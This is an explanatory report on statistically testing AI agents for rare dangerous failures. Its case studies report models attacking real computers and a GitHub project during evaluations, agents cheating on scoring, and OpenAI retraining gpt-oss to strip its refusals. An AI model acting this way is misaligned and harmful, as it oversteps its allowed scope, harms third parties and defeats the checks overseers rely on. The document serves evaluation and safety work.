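The best result an evaluator can hope for is no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Rate to rule out | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
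| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

Doctors use the approximation 3/n, which they call the rule of three, for side effects that have not yet occurred in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no events does not show the risk is zero.

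When no run fails, the usual standard error formula wrongly gives an error bar with no width, even after only five runs, because the estimated variance is 0 × 1/n = 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on such normal approximations are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. The exact binomial calculation above avoids this problem.

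A rule that allows no failures will reject many acceptable agents. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Allowing some failures helps but requires more runs. An evaluator who fixes the number of runs in advance can rule out a failure rate of 5% with one failure in 93 runs, two in 124 or three in 153.

How strongly a clean result, one with no harmful answers, supports a claim depends on the rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If a developer claims that a new model has halved the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 14. If the claimed drop is from 0.1% to 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because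 a model with either rate would probably pass.

### Failure rates too low to test

Direct testing also has low statistical power when failures are very rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. It describes current practice in frontier safety evaluations as brute force, in which evaluators sample runs, label each one and count the failures.

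Engineers have faced this problem with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failure must be no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so an engineer testing one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

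One way around this was to have separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification and use the majority output. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Engineers could test each version separately to a standard that takes a manageable number of runs, then calculate the system's failure rate.

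This calculation needs an assumption about how the failures combine. For three versions of a program that executes once a second, assuming independence gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence predicted.

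A test of moderate length would not expose the mistake. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no coincident failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a rate of three coincident failures per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have to measure the probability of coincident failures directly, which is infeasible when the required rate is so low.

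Estimating an interaction does not help with very rare failures, because showing that the interaction is too small to matter takes about as much testing as measuring the joint rate, or more.

AI agents are easier to test than flight control systems in one respect, because an evaluator can run thousands of copies at once. Three million ten-minute runs would take one copy 57 years, but 1,000 copies could finish them in three weeks. At a dollar a run, this would cost $3 million, not including the cost of checking the results. The long tasks in which serious failures are most plausible cost far more per run. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a short guide to saving evaluation runs, reports that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

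Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for an agent that does a million runs a day. Butler and Finelli saw two options for systems like this, both unappealing: accept a requirement that engineers can test, or stop trying to prove the rate by experiment.

Better attempts to cause the failure can help more than extra runs. In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a team of attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign by this team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean runs of an ordinary benchmark that has to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. But the evaluator needs some evidence that the attackers would succeed against a dangerous model.

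### Many runs on a few tasks

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent. Evaluators of agents often write a few tasks and run each one many times, because every task needs its own simulated network or company. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the tenth run of a task provides less information than the first run of a new one.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, repeated runs are as good as new tasks, and if ρ is 1, every run of a task has the same result. With m runs of each task, the variance of the overall rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

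design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 10 tasks run 30 times each with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 44 independent ones (300/6.8). If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 6.6%, compared with 1% for 300 independent runs. More repetitions of each task hardly help, because with ρ = 0.2, 10 tasks can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent runs.

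If no run fails, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results, because they don't vary within tasks or between them. The results would be the same whether the agent is safe on every kind of task or always fails on one kind that the evaluator happened to leave out. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other data, such as results from earlier models that did fail on the same tasks.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict the loss of precision. The loss varied a lot between two benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of the same school mathematics questions by changing details such as numbers, ρ was 0.74. A score from 100 problems had a standard error of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore this effect,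 contained the true score only 51% of the time.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation ρ was only 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from just two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Data from 10 earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. An evaluator can therefore use the correlation from earlier tests to plan a new one, although Qiu found that individual systems varied.

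Having a language model score the same answer several times, as some evaluators do, is even less useful than repeating a task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten such ratings were worth between one and two independent ratings, because a judge that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again.

Having few tasks can affect an estimate of the interaction less than an estimate of the joint rate. If the evaluator runs the same tasks in all four conditions, and a difficult task raises the failure rate by the same number of percentage points in each, the task's effect cancels in the interaction. With 300 runs, 10 tasks and ρ = 0.2, the variance of the interaction is then less than twice that of the joint rate, but only because 10 tasks give such a poor estimate of the joint rate. With 300 different tasks in the joint condition,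 compared with 75 tasks run once in each of the four conditions, the ratio is back to about 13. The cancellation is also doubtful for rare failures, since a task that never leads to a failure with the filter on may often lead to one with it off.

### Stopping a test early

Evaluators can save runs by stopping once their estimates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes in detail optstop, a free tool that AISI has released for this. For each task and group of tasks, the tool updates a credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with a stated probability (97% by default). It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide, or when further runs have almost stopped narrowing it.

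Pilditch tried Optstop on nine combinations of benchmark, type of score and level of performance, each with about 2,000 planned runs. It would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and its scores differed from those of the full tests by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was smaller for pass-or-fail scores than for graded scores because each pass-or-fail result contains less information.

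Rare failures are a harder case because the interval may already look narrow after 50 runs without a failure, even if the agent fails once in 100 runs. As a safeguard, when the estimated rate is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop, so a target of 5 points becomes a target of 1 point. The safeguard applies only to low rates because Pilditch designed it for capability tests, where a rare success matters. A safety evaluator therefore has to score each failure as 1 and each safe run as 0. With the opposite scoring, an agent that is safe in 99.5% of runs would not trigger the safeguard.

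In a simulation with a failure rate of about 0.65%, the tool without the safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10% for this simulation. At the default setting of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it.

There are other reasons not to rely on optstop for rare failures. Its model assumes that the failure rate on every task is at least 0.25%, so it cannot show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. In simulations with moderate differences between tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time, and they did worse when the true rate was exactly zero. A narrow interval is also the wrong goal for a release decision. If the threshold is 5%, an interval from 20% to 40%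 is wide but still shows that the failure rate is too high.

The tool is better suited to failure rates of several percent or more. Pilditch suggests using the runs it saves on these more frequent failures to test rare events, where the uncertainty matters most.

Stopping a test whenever the results look good is also risky. Suppose an evaluator plans to pass an agent after 59 clean runs, but one run fails and the evaluator extends the test to 93 runs, which allows one failure. Each rule on its own would pass an agent with a 5% failure rate at most 5% of the time. Using the second rule whenever an agent fails the first raises this to 7.5%, and further extensions would raise it more. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a measure of evidence called an e-value, which limits the chance of a false conclusion however often the evaluator checks the results.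 Methods like this are a better basis for stopping a safety test early than the width of an interval.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Some combinations include people, which makes each run far more expensive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do the work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with the safety classifiers off. The study directly tested the combination of a novice, an unfiltered model and a working laboratory, and used the internet-only group as a comparison to measure uplift.

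The main outcome was completing all three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

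Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They call the trial underpowered and calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

The trial was too small to estimate uplift precisely, but the same data are more informative about the joint rate. Four successes in 77 give an upper bound of about 11.5%, so someone with a threshold of 20% could have concluded that the rate was below it. This bound applies to novices working alone for eight weeks with the models of mid-2025, and novices with newer models could do better.

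Other outcomes suggested a modest benefit. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Recording partial progress gave the researchers more information per person than the final result alone, but it measures less directly whether a novice could finish.

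They also looked for interactions, such as whether models gave more help to people with more biology experience. They could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They found no significant interactions, but with 153 people, that is weak evidence that none exist.

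## Setting up and running a test of the combination

Most of the work in a direct test comes before the first run. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure, build the joint condition and write down how to interpret the result. A mistake in any of these steps usually produces a failure rate that looks ordinary, so each step needs its own check.

### Name the harm and the threshold

In the running example, the harm is an attack on a computer outside the test. That description doesn't make clear whether the agent has attacked a stranger's server if it scans it for weaknesses without breaking in, or logs in with a password it found on a public page. The evaluator should write down how to score cases like these, then ask two people to score the same 20 transcripts separately. If they disagree about several, the definition is too vague and the failure rate will depend on who scores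 the transcripts.

The evaluator also needs the threshold before seeing any results. A developer who already knows that an agent fails in 6% of runs can easily argue that 8% was always tolerable. Signs that the threshold was chosen to fit the results are a published failure rate with no threshold beside it, or a threshold dated after the runs.

Some harms, such as people making a biological weapon with a model's help, are too serious to measure by counting how often they happen. For these harms, developers describe the threshold in words, and the evaluator has to choose tests that stand in for it. The evaluator should explain this choice in the plan because it is a matter of judgement.

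### Set each factor at the worst credible level

The next step is to list every factor that could raise the failure rate and that a user, an attacker or an accident could change. In the running example, besides internet access and the filter, these include the wording of the request, the software on the machine, the number of attempts and the time allowed for each attempt.

The worst credible setting depends on who controls the factor and who the attacker is. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, an attacker may get around the filter for some requests but can't remove it. If anyone can download the model, anyone can delete the filter, so the worst credible setting is no filter. A budget of a million dollars is credible for a criminal gang or a government but not for a teenager, so the plan should specify which attackers it covers.

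If the settings are too mild, the agent will pass the test and then fail in use. Customers' logs will contain sessions much longer than any in the test, or tools that the evaluator never connected. If the settings are too harsh, the developer may hold back an agent over a failure that nobody will ever encounter. One sign of this is that the evaluator can't describe a person or an accident that would produce the condition being tested.

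Choosing the worst setting of each factor separately can also go wrong, because factors interact. Telling an agent that a task is urgent might make it more reckless when it has internet access but make it give up sooner when it doesn't. An evaluator who compared prompts with and without the urgent wording, but without internet access, would then pick the wrong one. When it is unclear which setting is worse, the evaluator can run both versions of the joint condition and pass the agent only if it passes in both. This doubles the number of runs but doesn't raise the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe agent, since an agent over the threshold in either version has at most a 5% chance of passing that version. With several such factors, there are soon too many versions to run, and the evaluator no longer has a known combination to test.

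### Elicit the model fully

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that test results give a lower bound on a system's capabilities, because a success proves that the system can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence, since an agent that fails to write an exploit may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens or misunderstood a tool. Weak elicitation therefore makes an agent look safer than it will be when used by someone who tries harder.

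Token limits often make an agent look less capable than it is. AISI found that raising the usual compute limits changes how capable agents appear and how difficult a task they can solve. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens allowed. If the rate is still climbing at the largest budget, the limit is holding the agent back. Transcripts can contain other signs of weak elicitation, such as refusals from a model that should have complied, or the same tool error again and again. Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model and little time with it, which makes weak elicitation more likely.

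The evaluator should tune prompts and tools on practice tasks and keep the scored tasks separate. Otherwise a high rate may partly reflect tuning to those tasks.

Whether full elicitation includes asking for the harm depends on the threat being tested. If the worry is a malicious user, the prompt should request the attack, as that user would. But if the worry is that the agent will attack strangers on its own initiative, requesting the attack would cause the failure the test is supposed to detect. The evaluator should then help the agent perform its assigned task as well as possible and leave the instructions as an ordinary customer would write them.

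### Check that every factor was present

The conditions in a test's configuration file may not match those the agent actually encounters. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported an error of this kind at Irregular, an outside company that tests its models. Irregular had designed hacking exercises without internet access and told the models that they were offline, but a configuration error left the connection open. One model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target. An agent's internet access and what the evaluator tells it about that access are separate factors, and the error produced a combination that nobody had meant to test, in which the agent was online but believed it was offline.

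Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude, its model, was in the same position, all in evaluations built by one partner. To look for more, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Waiting for complaints would have been a poor substitute, because two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

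The opposite error gets less attention because nothing dramatic happens. A firewall may block a connection that should be open, or the model's provider may leave a filter on. In the running example, if the internet works in only half the runs, the measured rate will average 10% instead of 14%. In the extreme case, it will average 20% instead of 40%. If 20 of 59 clean runs had no working connection, only 39 count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to 7.4%.

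The evaluator can avoid this by checking each factor in every run and keeping a record, for example:

| Factor | Setting | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open | A script on the agent's machine loads a known page at the start and end of the run |
| Misuse filter | Off | A harmless request that the filter always blocks gets through |
| Token budget | 10 million | The log shows whether the run reached the limit |
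| Instructions | Customer's usual prompt | The transcript contains the full text, and a person has solved the task with it |

If a check fails, the evaluator should exclude the run, whatever the agent did. But if the connection worked and the agent never went online, the run still counts, because some agents in ordinary use will do the same. Leaving out such runs would give the failure rate among agents that chose to go online, which is probably higher than the overall rate.

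### Fix the outcome, the number of runs and the stopping rule

The number of runs depends on the threshold and how similar the tasks are. With a threshold of 5% and a different task for each run, the evaluator might plan 234 runs and pass the agent if no more than six fail. The evaluator should write and date the plan before the first scored run.

The plan also has to define what counts as one failure. An agent that attacks five computers in a single run has failed once if the evaluator counts runs, but five times if the evaluator counts attacks. The evaluator should calculate the failure rate per run.

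The evaluator also needs a rule for runs that crash or reach the time limit. Dropping unfinished runs can hide failures, because an agent in the middle of an attack may take longer than one that has given up. The evaluator can check for this by counting every unfinished run as a failure. If that changes the conclusion, the test is inconclusive.

Automatic scoring can also mislead. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A program that checks only the answer can give the same mark to an agent that copies the answer from a website as to one that solves the problem. Somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts, including some from runs that the program scored as safe.

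Extending a test because of an unwelcome failure makes it easier for an unsafe agent to pass. By contrast, an evaluator who stops halfway for safety, for example because an agent has attacked a stranger, can conclude that the agent failed or that the test is incomplete, but not that it passed. Evaluators should write this rule into the plan before testing starts, along with the name of the person who can stop the runs.

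### Contain the test

A direct test creates the danger on purpose, so the containment has to work even if the agent does the worst thing the evaluator can imagine. The test needs limits outside the agent's control, such as network rules that allow only listed addresses, and a person or program that watches the runs live and can end them. An instruction to leave real systems alone is not containment, because the agent might ignore it.

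Containment can also remove one of the factors. If the network rules block most of the internet, the agent may effectively be in the closed-internet condition, and the test will give a result closer to 6% than to 14%. Many refused connections in the transcripts are a sign of this. A simulated internet avoids the problem but creates another if the agent can tell it is fake.

### Report the condition with the rate

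For the running example, a full result might be that, with the internet open and the filter off, 33 of 234 runs, each on a different task, ended in an attack on a computer outside the test. That is 14%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 19%. The record of settings and checks, the model version and the number of excluded runs belong next to these numbers. Unless the result includes the internet and filter settings, people will soon quote the 14% as the rate for ordinary customers, who have the filter.

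The SC Media commentary recommends keeping a record of every evaluation, as software companies do for changes to a live system. An evaluator who finds a configuration error three months later could then identify which runs it affected.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker would use a modified version instead. The attacker could retrain the model to stop refusing, then train it further in a dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, made both changes to gpt-oss before its release.

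The researchers retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, making one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They did not release the retrained versions.

The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats. No benchmark measures that directly, so Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3 model, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss scored no better than o3, it was probably below High as well. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

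A second comparison used three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These served as a baseline for estimating what the release would add to existing risks.

On a biology test made up of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, so testing only the released version would have given a misleading result.

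The overall results were less alarming. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on hacking challenges, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area.

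Wallace and colleagues kept the hardest hacking challenges out of the training and tried several ways besides training to elicit more from the model, none of which added more than four points. They also estimated that the model would solve about 75% of those challenges with 367 attempts. The largest credible number of attempts depends on the kind of attack. An attacker could make 367 attempts offline, for example when searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

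The transcripts also showed that web browsing had mattered little. The cybersecurity version had a browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing gave useful information in only 4%. The low scores therefore don't show how well a model that was good at finding help online would perform.

Wallace and colleagues raise many of the objections to their study themselves. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and more elaborate tools might have improved the scores. Some of the intervals are several points wide. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and an attacker could put some of it back. But they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose training data was filtered less, which suggests that an attacker would not gain much by restoring it.

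The tests also measure the harm only indirectly. Most of them consist of harmless questions about steps that a novice would find difficult, and nobody checked whether novices with the retrained model could do the work in a laboratory. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High. In biology, o3 may have been only slightly below, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

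Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, an error on the cautious side. But even with better measurement, if each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the comparison while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

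Their result also has a time limit, because developers can't recall an open-weight model and the methods for retraining it will improve. The worst credible setting will be more severe a few years later than it was in August 2025, so the study supports the release decision only if the margin was large enough to cover the difference.

### AISI's cyber evaluation of July 2026

AISI carried out the 122 runs from 25 to 28 July, with open internet access and the classifiers off, to compare an old simulated network with a new one. The runs were not designed to measure how often agents attack strangers, and AISI decided which actions counted as failures only after they had happened.

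It identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of runs for Mythos 5. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard calculation for small counts, and treat the runs as independent:

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
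| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

Even the low end of the interval for Mythos 5's rate is far above any sensible threshold for attacks on real people. Nine in 43 is plenty of evidence that this configuration was unsafe to run, but the rates are much weaker evidence of anything more specific.

One reason is that the runs affected each other, because an evaluator can't reset the internet between runs as they could a simulated network. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public in one of its two actions. The single failure for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore resulted partly from testing it alongside Mythos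 5, although OpenAI's account of the other action doesn't mention the token. The true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

The runs also mixed several conditions. Only some had the faulty prompt that made the task look impossible within the rules, so the 21% rate averages over solvable tasks and apparently impossible ones, and it would change with the proportion of each. The agents knew which simulated networks they could attack, and the prompt listed several systems as off limits, but AISI had not told them how they could use the internet.

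Without comparison runs, nobody can attribute the result to a single factor. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI did not run a test with those systems in place, so this is a prediction, though it may well be true.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later supplied one of the missing contrasts by replaying the evaluation from a particular point in a transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Because each model started from the same history, this is better evidence of a difference between models than the July counts. But 83% is the rate among runs that have already reached that point, so it can't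 replace the 21%, and quoting either figure without its condition would be misleading.

The zero for the other five models is not strong evidence that they are safe. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation and found similar behaviour in models from several companies, although it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

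### The hazard of creating the dangerous condition

The people most at risk from the test had not agreed to take part. AISI isolated the agents from its own systems, and no agent tried to break through that barrier, but the agents could reach everyone else directly through the internet connection. On 28 July, three days after the runs began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. Live monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner, but AISI had none.

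Willison (2026) was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that and the missing classifiers. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the thoroughness of AISI's technical report but questions why AISI was running such a test without better controls just four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

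AISI accepts much of this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It also admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and the outcome depended on people being alert. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public grew suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment, but an evaluator can't count on strangers to be this careful.

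After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI says it has tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, helped with this work. Most evaluations could then resume. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and AISI has added checks that tasks are correctly specified and have a permitted solution. In its later account of the investigation, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

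These changes make the tests safer but also alter the test conditions. An agent that can reach only approved websites has fewer ways to attack anyone, so a lower failure rate in AISI's next evaluation could come from the network controls, a better-behaved model or both. To compare the next model with Mythos 5, AISI would have to run Mythos 5 again under the new controls.

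## When the dangerous combination is unknown

AISI can repeat its July test because it now knows which conditions to recreate. An evaluator testing a new agent often has a long list of factors and does not know which are dangerous together. Testing every possible combination can take millions of runs, compared with only a few for one known combination.

### How many combinations there are

Suppose the evaluator lists 20 factors, each either present or absent. Besides internet access and the missing filter, the list might include a tight deadline, a saved password on the agent's machine and a second agent working nearby. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to choose two factors and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 ways to choose three. Setting all 20 factors gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conditions. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 clean runs each time:

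| Combinations | Number | Runs at 59 each |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 11,210 |
| Triples | 1,140 | 67,260 |
| Full settings | 1,048,576 | about 62 million |

At a dollar a run, an evaluator could afford to test every pair. At $100 a run, the pairs alone would cost $1.1 million.

Testing every pair can also miss failures that need three or more factors, because each test fixes the other 18 factors, usually as absent. An agent that fails only with internet access, no filter and a saved password would pass all 190 tests. Adding a 21st factor would create 20 more pairs and 190 more triples, and double the number of full settings.

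### Covering arrays

Software testers have the same problem, and they reduce it by testing many combinations in each run. A single run with 20 factors has some setting for all 190 pairs at once. A covering array is a set of tests chosen so that every setting of every pair, or of every triple, occurs at least once. For three factors, four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Internet open | Filter off | Urgent request |
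|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

A set of tests on three factors can include all four settings of every pair (neither factor, either one without the other, and both) without including a test where all three are present. An array that covers pairs can therefore miss a failure that needs all three factors.

The number of tests saved is much larger with more factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a word processor with ten ways to change highlighted text, such as bold, italic and underline. Each can be on or off, so testing every combination would take 1,024 tests, but 13 are enough to cover every setting of every triple. Ten factors have 120 triples with eight settings each, or 960 in all. Each test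 covers 120 of these, so the minimum possible is at least eight tests, and 13 is not many more than that.

According to NIST, the number of tests in an array is proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of settings for each factor and t is the number of factors in each combination. Going from 10 factors to 100 therefore roughly doubles the number of tests, although the number of triples rises from 120 to 161,700. Arrays become large mainly when they cover larger combinations, because each increase of one in t multiplies the number of tests by about v.

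The value of t that a tester needs depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure. In data from a NASA application, Kuhn and colleagues found that a single factor triggered 67% of failures. Combinations of up to two factors accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. Failures in other kinds of software took more factors, and testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. Slides from SBA Research (2019) show similar curves for ten sets of failure data, from medical devices, browsers, databases and other systems. None of the failures involved more than six factors.

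People may fail to notice bugs that need seven or eight factors because the settings that trigger them rarely occur together. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* offers some evidence against this. In several studies, test sets covering all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. NIST adds that such test sets, called covering arrays, are still not guaranteed to find every defect.

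The six-factor limit is less certain to apply to AI agents than to conventional programs. A conventional program chooses what to do next at branches, each of which usually depends on only a few values. For example, Kuhn and colleagues describe faulty code that runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. SBA Research counted the conditions in 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software and found a distribution similar to that of faults in untested programs. A language model has no such list of branches for each decision. It responds to everything in its input together, so a dozen small features of a situation could each make a failure slightly more likely.

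### Failures that happen only some of the time

Covering arrays also assume that a dangerous combination always causes a failure. For example, JMP, a statistical software company, defines a combination as detecting a failure if every test containing it fails. The assumption is reasonable for most software bugs, but an agent can fail once and then behave safely in the same condition.

If a combination causes failure in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the problem nine times in ten. The evaluator needs 29 runs of the combination for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 1 − 0.9²⁹ is just over 95%. With ten factors, the evaluator could run the 13-test array 29 times, for 377 runs in total. This is still far fewer than the 29,696 runs needed to test all 1,024 settings 29 times each.

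When a dangerous triple causes failure only some of the time, the array loses most of its advantage over setting every factor at random in every run. With two settings per factor, a given triple is present in one random run in eight. If it causes failure 10% of the time, one run in 80 will fail because of it, so 239 runs give the evaluator a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, whichever triple is dangerous. The array's advantage is much larger for bugs that always appear. Kuhn and colleagues report that with ten factors of four settings each, an array covers every triple in 151 tests, while random settings take more than 900. But an array guarantees only that each triple occurs at least once, and a triple that causes failure 10% of the time has to occur 29 times to give the same 95% chance.

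The 239 runs would be enough for a list of any length, but the number required roughly doubles with each additional factor the failure needs, reaching about 1,900 for six factors.

One failure doesn't show which factors were responsible. Suppose 20 factors are set at random and three of them together cause a failure. Each failed run will include those three and about half of the other 17. Each of the other 17 has only a 1 in 32 chance of being present in all five of the first five failures, so on average only about 0.5 of them will still be possible causes. Getting five failures takes about 400 runs. The evaluator can then build the suspected combination and test it directly.

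### A factor that nobody listed

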